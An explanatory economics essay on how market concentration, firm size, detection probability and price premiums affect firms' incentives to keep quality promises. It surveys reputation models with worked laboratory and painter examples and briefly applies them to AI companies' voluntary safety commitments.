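# Whether market concentration strengthens or weakens firms' reputational incentives, with application to AI developers' safety promises

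## Reputational incentives and market concentration: the question and its terms

A firm has a reputational incentive to keep a promise when it expects that breaking it would mean losing future business. Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales. Economists have modelled reputational incentives since the early 1980s and still disagree about how concentration affects them. In some models, competition gives firms a reason to be honest. In others, that reason disappears when competition becomes fierce, and in a few it appears and disappears as the number of rivals rises. The question arises wherever buyers must take a seller's word, as with restaurant kitchens and consultants. It now also arises for artificial intelligence (AI), because a few companies supply the most capable systems and make public promises about their safety.

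Competition could either weaken or strengthen a firm's incentive to keep its promises, and Vanin (2009), in *Competition, Reputation and Cheating*, describes the two effects as a carrot and a stick. The carrot is the profit that a trusted firm keeps earning. Rivals reduce that profit, so a firm in a crowded market has less to protect by being honest. The stick is the loss of customers after a broken promise. Rivals make that loss more likely, since a disappointed diner with a good restaurant next door will leave, while a diner in a one-restaurant town may well come back. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, makes the case against competition, arguing that firms fighting for customers bid away the extra profit that made high quality worth supplying. Hörner (2002), in *Reputation and Competition*, argues in favour of competition because the threat of losing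 customers induces good firms to make an effort.

### What the buyer cannot see

Neither intuition matters much where buyers can check quality before they pay. Nelson, in *Advertising as Information*, distinguishes qualities that shoppers can judge by inspection, such as the style of a dress, from those they learn only after buying, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna. Products like the tuna are called experience goods. Nelson points out that buyers control the makers of these goods mainly by deciding whether to buy again. Advertising is a poor substitute for that control. A company has good reason to tell the truth when it says its medicine is for upset stomachs, because people with other complaints would not buy it twice. But it will call the medicine the most soothing on the market whether or not that is true.

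A buyer may not know what a seller does or what the seller is like. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008), in *Seller Reputation*, illustrate both problems with a chef. Diners can't see whether the chef buys fresh, expensive ingredients or cheap ones. Economists call this problem of hidden actions moral hazard. Diners also may not know whether the chef has talent, and this problem of hidden types is called adverse selection. "Reputation" means something slightly different in each case. With hidden types, it is buyers' belief about what the seller is like, which they revise as they see results. With hidden actions, it is their belief about what the seller will choose to do, given what the seller stands to gain or lose. Most real sellers present both problems.

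Unchecked, adverse selection can stop trade that would benefit both buyers and sellers. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, imagines used cars whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car should be sold. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all of them sell at one price. Suppose the price is 1. Only owners of cars worth less than 1 will sell, so the average quality on offer is 0.5. A car of that quality is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so buyers will not pay 1. The same holds at every other price, and no car is sold. Akerlof concludes more generally that sellers who pass off bad goods as good ones do harm beyond the money they take from buyers, because they also drive honest sellers out of business.

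Reputation is one remedy, and in models of market concentration it mainly addresses hidden action. A firm in these models cheats by supplying lower quality than it promised in order to cut costs.

### The condition for honesty

A firm that cheats gains now and loses later, so it has to compare money at different dates. Economists do this by discounting at an interest rate, r. At a rate of 10 percent, $100 due in a year is worth about $91 today, because $91 in the bank would grow to about $100. An endless stream of $100 a year, starting next year, is worth $100 divided by r, which is $1,000 at 10 percent and $400 at 25 percent. In models of reputation, a high r can stand for anything that makes the future count for less, such as a café owner's plan to close next summer.

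Bar-Isaac (2004), in *Imperfect competition and commitment*, states the general condition under which a firm will bear the cost of keeping its word. The saving from cheating today must not exceed the discounted value of being trusted minus the discounted value of being distrusted. Write S for what cheating adds to this year's profit, T for the yearly profit of a trusted firm and D for the yearly profit of a distrusted one. If customers find out by the end of the year and never trust the firm again, the condition is

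**S ≤ (T − D) / r**

Much of this literature builds on Klein and Leffler's 1981 account, which is the special case where nobody buys from a firm known to have cheated, so D is zero.

Customers may not find out that a firm has cheated. If q is the detection probability, the chance that a year's cheating becomes known, then the right-hand side shrinks to q(T − D)/r. Even when the condition holds, honesty is possible but not guaranteed. Bar-Isaac notes that his model always has another equilibrium, in which customers expect low quality, pay accordingly, and get it, because a firm that nobody would believe has no reason to be honest.

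### How concentration moves every term

An invented example shows how rivals affect the condition. House painters in a remote valley promise two coats of paint. Skipping the second coat saves a painter $1,000 a house, and the homeowner finds out only when the paint peels the following year. The interest rate is 10 percent.

| Painters in the valley | Houses each paints in a year | Saving from cheating (S) | Yearly profit if trusted (T) | Yearly profit if distrusted (D) | Future loss, (T − D)/r | Does honesty pay? |
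|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | $40,000 | $60,000 | $57,000 | $30,000 | No |
| 3 | 15 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $3,000 | $120,000 | Yes |
| 20 | 3 | $3,000 | $240 | $0 | $2,400 | No |

The lone painter has captive customers, who keep buying after a broken promise because they have nowhere better to go. Once they know about the missing coat, they pay less for the job, but a one-coat job also costs less to do, so the painter ends up only $3,000 a year worse off. With three painters in the valley, most of a cheat's customers go elsewhere. With twenty, they all do, but price competition has cut the profit on honest work to $80 a house, so a painter who loses those customers loses little profit.

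Bar-Isaac's point is that other numbers would give other answers, because all three terms fall as rivals arrive but need not fall at the same speed. A smaller S favours honesty, since a firm with fewer jobs has fewer chances to cut corners. A smaller T works against honesty. A smaller D favours it, but D can't fall below zero, because a firm that is making losses can close. Bar-Isaac shows that in his model, once a distrusted firm can sell nothing, further competition only erodes the margin by which the condition holds. He also traces his disagreement with Kranton to D. Kranton assumed that customers can hold a firm that once sold low quality to zero profit ever after. D is then zero from the outset, so extra rivals can't add to the punishment and affect only the reward. Much therefore depends on how much profit a distrusted firm would make in a concentrated market, which is an empirical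 question for each industry.

Detection can matter as much as the number of rivals. If peeling paint came to light in only one case in ten, each of the three painters would face an expected future loss of $12,000 instead of $120,000. That is less than the $15,000 saved by cheating, so they too would do better to cheat.

### Measuring concentration

The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. To compute it, one squares each firm's percentage share of the market and adds up the squares. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent:

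900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600

A monopoly scores 10,000, the maximum. The valley would score about 3,333 with three equal painters and 500 with twenty. Squaring gives extra weight to large firms, so the index depends on how unequal the firms' shares are as well as on the number of firms. A market with four equal firms scores 2,500, but one with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent scores 5,200.

American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 points on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 merger guidelines, gives the examples of a market with five equal firms, which scores 2,000, and one with six, which scores 1,667. The agencies may also count the significant competitors, which they find most useful when market shares are hard to measure or when a wide gap separates the main firms from the small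 ones.

The HHI is not a reliable measure of how hard firms compete, as Syverson (2019) explains in *Macroeconomics and Market Power*. Market power, in the textbook definition, is a firm's ability to influence the price at which it sells, and it is measured by the gap between price and marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit). Concentration can be a fair guide to that gap. In the standard Cournot model, where firms sell identical goods and each chooses how much to produce, the average margin as a share of price equals the HHI, written as a fraction of its maximum, divided by the elasticity of demand (the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent). With an HHI of 2,600 and an elasticity of 2, the margin is 0.26/2, or 13 percent of the price.

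In other markets, firms can have market power even though concentration is low. A large city may have hundreds of hairdressers and an HHI close to zero, yet each has regular clients who would pay more rather than switch to a stranger. Syverson makes the general point with monopolistic competition, in which very many small firms sell differing products. Concentration in such a market is minimal, but market power may be large.

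Ease of substitution, meaning how readily customers switch from one firm's product to another's, can also change while the list of firms stays the same. Suppose a website lets shoppers compare every seller of the same washing machine. Sellers with high costs lose customers, the cheapest sellers grow, and margins shrink. Syverson works through a model in which closer substitution raises concentration and lowers margins together. He objects to the index because concentration is a result of competition, not a cause of it, so a high figure by itself cannot show whether a market has too little competition or a great deal.

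The distinction matters for reputation because the terms of the condition depend on different features of the market. The trusted firm's profit, T, depends on market power, while the distrusted firm's profit, D, depends on whether customers can easily switch to something about as good. The HHI measures neither feature directly. Vanin's own model separates the closeness of substitutes from the number of firms. In it, firms choose their quality on entering a market, and customers discover it after one round of purchases. Closer substitutes lower average quality at the start and make customers less trusting. Honest firms have to compete in both rounds and cheats only in the first, so tougher competition reduces honest firms' profits more. The number of firms has no clear relation to average quality.

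### What an AI company promises

A frontier AI supplier is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models and sells access to them. Its safety promises are public, mostly voluntary commitments about testing, safeguards or the conditions under which it will release a model. A prominent example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* describes them as voluntary, and AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a framework defining the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Customers cannot easily check whether a company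 keeps such promises, because they see the model's answers but not how thoroughly the company tested it (a hidden action) or how much its managers care about the result (a hidden type). Buyers of other services can sometimes protect themselves with a contract that ties payment to performance, and the state can enforce some promises through the courts, though Vanin observes that compliance is often hard to verify and that enforcement is costly even when verification is easy. Where neither law nor contract binds an AI company to its safety promise, its reasons for keeping the promise are its own convictions and the business it expects to lose by breaking it.

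## The price premium that a cheating firm loses

Losing customers hurts a firm only if it was making money on them. Klein and Leffler (1981) therefore conclude, in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, that the ordinary competitive price may give firms no financial reason to keep a promise about quality. Buyers who want the promise kept then have to pay more than it costs the firm to keep it, so that the firm loses profit if it cheats and they leave.

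Klein and Leffler credit the idea to Adam Smith, who remarked in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than other workmen of equal skill because customers trusted them with precious materials. Klein and Leffler worked out how large the extra payment must be and how it can last in a market that anyone may enter.

### Why every firm cheats at the competitive price

Klein and Leffler remove every other reason for honesty to find out what repeat business can achieve alone. In their model, no court enforces promises about quality, and managers care only about wealth, not honesty itself. The state only prevents theft, so customers choose whom to deal with and must pay for what they receive.

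They then assume that customers punish cheating as harshly as they can. Buyers know which firm made what they bought and share information at no cost, so if a firm cheats one customer, all of them know by the next period. They never forget, and the firm cannot start again in the same industry under a new name.

At the competitive price, even such alert buyers cannot keep firms honest. Perfect competition pushes the price down to the average cost of production, which includes whatever the owner's skills could earn elsewhere. Klein and Leffler assume at first that a firm can recover the value of all its equipment when it closes. A firm that loses every customer can therefore move into another trade and be no worse off. Cheating brings it one period of extra profit and no later loss, so every firm cheats.

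Buyers foresee this and pay only for quality they can check in advance, so firms supply only that. Firms deceive nobody, but buyers who would have paid for something better cannot get it.

A higher price can deter cheating because an honest firm collects it in every period, while a cheat collects it only once. Klein and Leffler show that some price will be high enough unless a cheating firm can expand enormously before its customers notice. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a sufficient price exists as long as the cheat's extra output is less than 20 times what it would have produced honestly. Few manufacturers could expand that much in one period. An issuer of paper money could, because printing another note costs almost nothing, and Klein and Leffler offer this as a reason governments usually supply money.

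No price premium can deter a firm from cheating if everyone knows when the firm will close. In its final year the firm has no future sales to lose, so it cheats, and buyers who expect this pay only for low quality. The firm then has no premium to protect in the year before, so it cheats that year too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Klein and Leffler note that a premium can still deter cheating if buyers know that firms eventually close but not when a particular firm will.

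### The quality-assuring price

Klein and Leffler used rising cost curves. Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* recasts their argument as a repeated game with constant costs, and Klerman's *Reputational Economies of Scale* takes the same approach. In this version, a firm spends c to make each unit of the promised quality and nothing to make a bad one.

Assuming that a bad product costs nothing to make is unrealistic for most goods, but it fits some services. Suppose a laboratory tests well water for households. Analysing a sample costs it c, and inventing a result costs it nothing. Customers pay a price p at the end of the year, when they also discover whether the results were real. They never return to a laboratory that invented results.

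An honest laboratory earns p − c on each sample, year after year. At an interest rate of r, the value today of that endless stream is

**(p − c) / r**

A laboratory that cheats keeps the whole price but receives it only once, a year from now. Its value today is

**p / (1 + r)**

Honesty pays at least as well as cheating if the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by r(1 + r) gives (1 + r)(p − c) ≥ rp. Subtracting rp from each side leaves p − (1 + r)c ≥ 0, or

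**p ≥ (1 + r)c**

The lowest price that meets this condition is the quality-assuring price, p* = (1 + r)c. It follows from applying the general condition for honesty, S ≤ (T − D)/r, to a single sample, where cheating saves S = c, a trusted laboratory earns T = p − c, and a distrusted one earns D = 0.

Suppose a proper water test costs $1 and the interest rate is 5 percent, so the quality-assuring price is $1.05. At a price of $1.03, an honest laboratory earns three cents a year forever, which is worth $0.60 today. A cheating laboratory earns $1.03 once, at the end of the year, which is worth about $0.98 today, so the laboratory cheats. At $1.10, honesty earns the laboratory ten cents a year, worth $2.00 today, while cheating is worth about $1.05, so it tests the water. At $1.05, both are worth $1.

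The five-cent premium is a year's interest on the dollar that the laboratory passes up by testing properly, because the laboratory has to earn a normal return on that dollar. Klein and Leffler compare the premium to "protection money" that consumers pay to make firms perform.

Neither the number of samples nor the number of laboratories appears in the formula. A laboratory with ten times the business has ten times as much to gain and to lose from cheating, so its size doesn't affect whether cheating pays unless it makes cheating easier to detect. The number of rivals can affect honesty in this model only by changing the price or how many customers leave.

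Bad work usually costs something to produce, which reduces the premium needed to keep a firm honest. *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality When Buyers Do Not Know the Sellers' Cost?* (Rasmusen and Perri, 2000) gives this premium as the interest on what the firm saves by cheating, which is the difference in cost between good and bad work. If a laboratory can cheat only by substituting a crude test that costs 60 cents, it saves 40 cents on each sample. The premium falls to two cents and the quality-assuring price to $1.02.

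Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, uses the same logic to assess minimum standards. A law that forbids any test worse than the crude one reduces how much a firm can save by cheating, which lowers the price customers must pay for the full test. It also removes cheaper tests that some customers would have preferred. Shapiro finds that the best standard will generally exclude some goods that people want to buy.

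The premium must be much larger if cheating stays hidden for long. In an earlier version of the paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), Shapiro shows that slow discovery, infrequent purchases and forgiving customers all work like a higher interest rate. If customers needed ten years to find out that the results were invented, the quality-assuring price for a $1 test would be $1 compounded at 5% a year for ten years, or about $1.63. If they instead had a one-in-ten chance each year of finding out promptly, the premium would be ten times as large, and the price $1.50. Shapiro gives a product's safety features as an example of a quality that buyers may be unable to judge even after purchase.

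Buyers pay more to sellers with good reputations. Jolivet, Jullien and Postel-Vinay (2014) studied sales of books, CDs, video games and DVDs on PriceMinister, a large French shopping site, and estimated that a seller's reputation has a strong positive effect on price. It is harder to establish whether the premium is large enough to deter cheating, because that depends on how much a seller could save by cheating and how soon buyers would notice.

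### How the premium survives free entry

If trusted firms earn more than their costs, other firms should want to enter the market, and in most markets they would bid the price down until the extra profit was gone. A theory that relies on a lasting premium to keep firms honest has to explain why entry doesn't eliminate it.

Part of Klein and Leffler's answer is that a lower price would not attract anyone. Buyers in their model know production costs, so they can calculate the quality-assuring price. If that price is $1.05 and a laboratory offers tests at $1.02, buyers can infer that it will gain more from inventing the results than from running the tests, and they stay away. Kranton disputes this step, but if it holds, newcomers must compete on something other than price.

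Klein and Leffler suggest that firms compete by spending on their brand names. A laboratory that tests 1,000 samples a year at $1.05 each earns a premium of $50 a year, which is worth $1,000 at a 5 percent rate of return. Rival laboratories would each spend up to $1,000 to obtain that premium, for example on an elaborate sign that displays the owner's name and has no resale value. After that spending, the $50 a year is only an ordinary return, so no other laboratory has a reason to enter. The established laboratories still have something to lose, because a sign with a disgraced name on it is worthless. Klein and Leffler liken such assets to collateral that the firm forfeits if it cheats.

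The laboratory stays honest to protect the $50 a year it expects to earn in future. As Klein and Leffler say, the money already spent on the sign is gone whether or not the laboratory cheats. The sign does help customers who are unsure what a test costs to run, because a firm that spends $1,000 on its name must expect to earn the money back, and it can do so only if its price includes a premium.

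On this view, even advertising that contains no facts about the product can inform buyers. Klein and Leffler use this idea to explain why firms hire celebrities to endorse goods and publicise the fees. They also note that generic brands had 7 percent of the regular aspirin market but only 1 percent of the children's aspirin market, as one would expect if parents pay more for assurance when a bad product could do more harm. These figures are weak evidence, because doctors' recommendations or habit could produce the same pattern.

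Productive equipment can also serve as collateral if the firm can't resell it for what it cost. Klein and Leffler describe franchise companies that own the land under a franchisee's shop. The franchisee pays for the fittings and would lose them if the company ended the arrangement, so it has a reason to maintain quality even without a high price. In industries that require a lot of such investment, the competitive price may already include enough margin to keep firms honest.

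Rasmusen and Perri object that nothing in the original model makes firms spend the premium. If all firms have the same costs and buyers know them, buyers learn nothing from an expensive sign. The firms that buyers happen to trust keep making profits, while equally capable newcomers find no customers. Rasmusen and Perri show that the spending makes sense if some firms can produce high quality more cheaply than others and buyers can't see which ones. The more capable firms can then prove themselves by spending an amount that the others could not recover. This fails if the less capable firms can produce low quality more cheaply than the capable ones, because they could recover the money by cheating for a single period.

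Shapiro offers a different explanation, in which new firms build their reputations by selling at a loss. Buyers have no reason to trust an unknown firm, so they pay it only what the lowest quality costs to produce. If inventing a result costs nothing, a new laboratory has to test the first year's samples for free, losing $1 on each. After that it can charge $1.05, and the premium of five cents a year is worth the $1 it lost. If the worst legal test costs 60 cents, the new laboratory charges 60 cents and loses 40 cents on each sample in the first year. It then earns a premium of two cents a year, which is worth the 40 cents it lost.

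The argument depends on the low introductory price, because if unknown firms could charge more than the cost of the worst quality, dishonest firms could enter, sell the worst quality at a profit for one period and disappear. Buyers in Shapiro's model protect themselves by expecting the worst quality from every newcomer. Kranton notes that Shapiro admitted these expectations were not fully rational, since newcomers supply better quality on average than buyers expect.

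An unavoidable entry cost would absorb the premium just as well. In Klerman's example, opening a laboratory costs $1,000 and the district needs 10,000 tests a year. Each laboratory must test 1,000 samples a year for its premiums to repay the cost of opening, so there is room for ten. If opening costs $5,000, each must test 5,000 samples and there is room for two. The HHI rises from 1,000 to 5,000, but in both cases the price is $1.05 and every laboratory is honest. In Allen's *Reputation and Product Quality* (1984), too, the price can equal a firm's average cost and still exceed the cost of making one more unit.

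The entry cost has to be a single payment because, as Rasmusen (1989) points out in *A Simple Model of Product Quality with Elastic Demand*, an annual charge would not work. A licence fee of $50 a year would take the whole premium from a laboratory with 1,000 samples, leaving it with nothing to lose by cheating. A one-time fee of $1,000 would leave the future premiums intact.

In all these versions, a firm can earn a premium without having a monopoly or colluding with its rivals. Shapiro warns that accountants who don't count a firm's reputation as an asset will overestimate its rate of return, and may wrongly conclude that the firm has market power. High margins in a market where buyers rely on trust are therefore poor evidence that competition is weak.

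### What a monopolist stands to lose

A monopolist can easily obtain a premium because no rival will bid its price down. Klein and Leffler add that market power can limit the gains from cheating, because a firm with market power cannot sell more without lowering its price. By the simple condition, a laboratory that charges $3 for a $1 test has ample reason to be honest, since its price is almost three times the quality-assuring price.

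But the simple condition assumes that all the customers leave. In the 1989 paper, Rasmusen explains that buyers avoid a cheating firm because they can get high quality from another firm. A monopolist's customers have no other firm to go to.

*Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding* (Rasmusen 2016) examines a monopolist that, like the lone house painter, can keep selling at a lower price after it has cheated. Suppose customers value the crude 60-cent test at 90 cents. A monopolist that passes it off as the full test will lose their trust, but it can then sell them the crude test openly for 90 cents and make 30 cents on each. It therefore has less to lose than a competitive laboratory and needs a higher price to stay honest, $1.32 instead of $1.02.

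Rasmusen proves that in this model honest, high-quality work is possible under monopoly in exactly the same circumstances as under competition. Customers will pay a monopolist $1.32 for the full test if it is worth at least that much to them. In a competitive market the full test costs only $1.02, but customers can also buy the crude one for 60 cents, which leaves them 30 cents better off than buying nothing. They will choose the full test only if it leaves them at least as well off, which means it must be worth at least $1.32 to them.

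Rasmusen's monopolist has to cut its price after cheating, but some captive customers may have to go on paying the full price. The following extension of the simple model, which is new and unpublished, shows how such customers change the condition for honesty. Let λ (lambda) be the share of customers who leave for good after a broken promise, and let the rest pay the same price forever. In the laboratory example, families who want to know whether their water is safe would leave and buy bottled water. People who need a certificate to sell a house would stay, since the certificate is valid whether or not anyone tested the water. Letting λ vary is reasonable because Bar-Isaac and Tadelis count buyers' sensitivity to reputation among the main factors that determine how well reputation works.

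Honesty is still worth (p − c)/r for each sample that the laboratory now handles in a year. Cheating is worth p/(1 + r) for the first year, as before, plus the payments of the captive customers. Those amount to (1 − λ)p a year, starting a year later, and the laboratory spends nothing to earn them. Their value today is (1 − λ)p/(r(1 + r)). Honesty therefore pays if

(p − c)/r ≥ p/(1 + r) + (1 − λ)p/(r(1 + r))

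Multiplying both sides by r(1 + r) gives (1 + r)(p − c) ≥ rp + (1 − λ)p. The right-hand side equals (1 + r)p − λp. Taking (1 + r)p from both sides and reversing the signs leaves

**λp ≥ (1 + r)c**

If every customer leaves, λ is 1 and the condition is Klein and Leffler's. If only some leave, the condition depends on λp, the yearly revenue that the laboratory would lose for each sample it now handles, rather than on the price alone.

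If a test costs $1 and the interest rate is 5 percent, λp must be at least $1.05. The table compares three markets, with values per sample.

| Market | Price (p) | Share who leave (λ) | Revenue at risk (λp) | Value of honesty | Value of cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fierce competition | $1.02 | 1.0 | $1.02 | $0.40 | $0.97 | Cheats |
| A few rivals | $1.50 | 0.8 | $1.20 | $10.00 | $7.14 | Honest |
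| Monopolist with captive customers | $3.00 | 0.3 | $0.90 | $40.00 | $42.86 | Cheats |

As with the painters, the two laboratories that cheat do so for different reasons. More patience would make the competitive laboratory honest, since at any interest rate below 2 percent it would rather keep its two cents a year. It would not make the monopolist honest, because cheating leaves the monopolist better off in every later year as well as in the first. An honest monopolist makes $2.00 a year on each sample. After cheating, it keeps 70 percent of its customers and spends nothing on tests, so it makes $2.10 a year for each sample it used to handle.

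A monopolist that charges $3 would stay honest if at least 35 percent of its customers would leave when it cheated. For a laboratory that charges $1.50, the required share is 70 percent, and for one that charges $1.05, it is 100 percent. A high margin can therefore make up for a weak threat of exit, up to a point. When rivals disappear from a market, p tends to rise and λ tends to fall, and the incentive to be honest grows or shrinks depending on which changes by the larger proportion.

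The assumption that captive customers go on paying the same price may be wrong in either direction. A monopolist that already charges each customer the most he or she would pay would have to cut its price for a worse product, as in Rasmusen's model. One that had kept its price down to attract the families could raise it once only the house sellers were left, which would make cheating even more tempting.

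The figures in the table illustrate the condition and are not evidence about real markets. A modest change can reverse a result. If a firm can cheat only by using the crude test, which costs $0.60, the condition becomes λ(p − 0.60) ≥ 1.05 × 0.40, so the left-hand side must be at least $0.42. It is $0.72 for the monopolist, which therefore stays honest even though 70 percent of its customers are captive.

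## Whether a larger firm has more to lose

People often expect a dominant firm to protect its reputation more carefully than a small rival, because more revenue depends on it. Klerman finds this assumption throughout law and economics. Scholars have used it to explain why accounting firms can vouch for their clients' books, why mass-market products tend to be safe, and why companies exploit one-sided contracts less often than consumers do. If the assumption is right, merging several small firms into a large one should make promises more reliable.

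### Why doubling sales changes nothing

A firm with more sales also has more to gain from cheating. Iacobucci points out in *Reputational Economies of Scale, with Application to Law Firms* (2012) that selling more products raises both the long-run value of a good reputation and the short-run profit from cheating. Rasmusen made the same point in 2016. In the basic model of repeat business, the two effects are equal.

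If the water-testing laboratory sells q tests a year at a price of p, and a proper test costs it c, honesty pays at least as well as cheating when

**q(p − c)/r ≥ qp/(1 + r)**

If the laboratory doubles its sales, the condition becomes

**2q(p − c)/r ≥ 2qp/(1 + r)**

The 2s cancel, and so does q. A laboratory of any size therefore needs the same quality-assuring price, (1 + r)c.

If tests cost $1 and interest is 5 percent, as before, a laboratory that sells 100,000 tests a year at $1.03 will cheat even though its reputation is worth $60,000. One that sells 100 tests a year at $1.10 will stay honest to protect a reputation worth $200.

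Iacobucci does argue that size often helps keep a firm honest when it sells its products at different times, because the firm then risks its whole reputation to save money on only some of them. Suppose one district has its water tested in spring and another in autumn, with 500 samples in each. If a different laboratory served each district, each would risk the premium on 500 samples a year to save $500. A single laboratory that cheated in spring would also save $500, but if the news spread before autumn, it would lose the premium on all 1,000. The premium needed to keep it honest falls from five cents to about two and a half. Iacobucci applies this reasoning to law firms, where it suggests that larger partnerships have an advantage and helps explain why partners share their profits.

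### When customers notice only some of the bad work

Klerman accepts the cancellation but rejects the assumption that customers always discover cheating. A car with a badly made part may run for years without an accident, but if the manufacturer sells a million of them, at least one will almost certainly have an accident.

In his model, which he published with Miguel de Figueiredo in 2021, each bad unit has the same small chance, ρ (rho), of coming to a customer's notice. The chance that none of q bad units does so is (1 − ρ) multiplied by itself q times. The probability that the firm's cheating comes to light in a given year is therefore

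**s = 1 − (1 − ρ)^q**

A single discovery is enough to drive every customer away, but a laboratory that escapes notice can collect the full price again the following year. It earns qp in the first year for certain, in the second year with probability 1 − s, in the third with probability (1 − s)², and so on. That stream is worth qp/(r + s) today. Setting this equal to the value of honesty, q(p − c)/r, and solving for p gives the quality-assuring price:

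**p = (r + s)c/s**

This equals c + rc/s, so the premium is a year's interest on the saving, divided by the chance of detection. The table shows the price of a test that costs $1 to run if customers notice one invented result in a thousand and the interest rate is 5 percent.

| Samples a year (q) | Chance of detection in a year (s) | Quality-assuring price |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | $6.02 |
| 100 | 9.5% | $1.53 |
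| 1,000 | 63.2% | $1.08 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | $1.05 |

Growing from 100 samples to 1,000 lowers the price by about 45 cents. Growing from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers it by only three cents, and any further growth lowers it by less than a thousandth of a cent, because detection is already almost certain. As a rough guide, growth stops helping when yearly sales reach 5/ρ, which is 5,000 samples here. If customers noticed only one bad unit in a million, growth would stop helping at about five million.

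The effect of a merger therefore depends on how large the firms already are. If twenty laboratories share a market of 2,000 samples, each handles 100 and must charge $1.53 to be trusted. If they merged into two, each would handle 1,000 and would need to charge only $1.08. In a market of 100,000 samples, twenty laboratories would already handle 5,000 each, and merging them would barely change the price.

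Klerman also shows that detection can cause concentration. If some laboratories win long-term contracts with large public buyers, their extra sales make cheating easier to detect. Households can then trust these laboratories at a lower price, which lets them drive smaller laboratories out of business. The large firms in such a market are trustworthy, but they are large partly because customers could trust them.

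A large firm might try to escape notice by cheating only a few customers. Klerman proves that this isn't profitable at the quality-assuring price. The first few bad tests add more to the risk of detection than later ones do, so a laboratory that cheats at all does best to cheat on every test. But the proof assumes that one bad test makes every customer leave. Rasmusen describes a model by Cai and Obara in which customers judge a firm by its average quality. In that model, a larger firm is more tempted to cheat in a few of its markets, because those markets are a smaller fraction of its sales.

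Klerman thinks that allowing for accidental defects would probably strengthen the advantage of size. If a firm sells ten products and one is faulty, customers can't tell whether the firm was careless or unlucky, but if it sells a million and 100,000 are faulty, there is little doubt that it was careless. The press is also more likely to report a defect that affects many people, so the absence of bad press is better evidence of quality for a large firm than for a small one.

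A larger firm has more reason to behave well even when everyone knows when it will close, provided that some firms are honest by nature. Klerman considers a firm that will trade for two periods. Customers would pay $1 for good work and nothing for bad work, and they believe with probability φ that the firm is honest by nature. An opportunistic firm will cheat in the last period, but it may behave well in the first so that customers still trust it in the second. If money received a period later is worth δ times as much, good behaviour in the first period is profitable when φ is at least c/(δs). Suppose good work costs 30 cents and the interest rate is 5 percent. With the detection rates in the table, an opportunistic firm with 10,000 sales behaves well in the first period if φ is at least 32 percent. The threshold rises to 50 percent for a firm with 1,000 sales, and a firm with 100 sales cheats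 whatever customers believe.

These results all assume that each sale gives customers a separate chance to discover the cheating. Suppose instead that only an inspector could discover invented results, and that the inspector visited one laboratory in ten each year. Then s would be 10 percent for both large and small laboratories, and size would cancel out again. This matters for AI companies' safety promises because heavy use may reveal that a model is dangerous but not that the company skipped a test.

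### Total loss, detection and profit margin

The claim that a large firm has more to lose could mean that its total loss would be larger, that customers are more likely to catch it, or that it makes more profit on each sale. Rearranging Klerman's condition shows how each affects honesty. Cheating doesn't pay if

**s(p − c)/r ≥ c**

The left side is the expected future loss on each sample, and the right side is the saving. The number of sales affects the comparison only through s, while market power affects it through the margin, p − c. The total loss doesn't appear in the condition. The table applies the condition to four laboratories with the same costs, interest rate and ρ as before.

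| Samples a year | Price | Yearly profit from honesty | Expected future loss per $1 saved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1.04 | $400 | $0.80 | Cheats |
| 10,000 | $1.10 | $1,000 | $2.00 | Honest |
| 100 | $1.40 | $40 | $0.76 | Cheats |
| 100 | $2.00 | $100 | $1.90 | Honest |

The large laboratory that charges $1.04 has four times as much yearly profit at stake as the small one that charges $2.00, yet only the large one cheats. Size and market power often go together, but a firm can have one without the other. A supermarket chain may have enormous sales and thin margins, while the only vet in a remote valley has few clients and can charge them well above cost. A high margin deters cheating only if customers would leave a firm that cheats, which a monopolist's captive customers would not.

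### Sharing one brand across several products

Large firms often sell many products under one name, and a scandal over one of them can damage the rest. Rasmusen cites a study by Swaminathan and colleagues in which a grocery company put its established brand on a new product that failed. People who had been buying the company's original product then bought less of it.

This spillover can make a firm more trustworthy, because cheating on one product puts the profit on another at risk. Rasmusen finds that only a firm with a monopoly in at least one product can use the spillover. Suppose customers discover all cheating promptly, and a laboratory wants to add a soil test that also costs $1 to run. Customers will pay at most $1.02 for it, which is below the quality-assuring price of $1.05, so a laboratory that sold only soil tests would cheat.

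A laboratory in a competitive market can't solve the problem by selling water tests too. If it sells equal numbers of both, it needs a combined premium of ten cents on each pair, so it would have to charge $1.08 for the water test. Its rivals sell honest water tests at $1.05 and would take its customers. At $1.05, the profit on a water test is just enough to keep the laboratory honest about water, so it can't also give the laboratory a reason to be honest about soil.

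A monopolist that charges $3 for a water test makes a large profit on each one. If it sells 1,000 tests of each kind and cheating would drive away all its customers, honesty is worth $40,400 and cheating on both is worth about $3,800. Customers can therefore trust its soil test at $1.02. The guarantee costs the monopolist nothing, because it loses its profit on water tests only if it cheats.

A monopolist can use the same advantage to take over a market from honest competitors, but Rasmusen shows that customers can still gain. If two monopolists from other markets compete for the soil business, the price can fall below what single-product laboratories would need to charge to stay honest. Customers may also be better off at a higher price if the monopolists supply a proper test where previously only a crude one was available. A regulator who saw only a higher price and fewer sellers might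 wrongly conclude that competition had been unfair.

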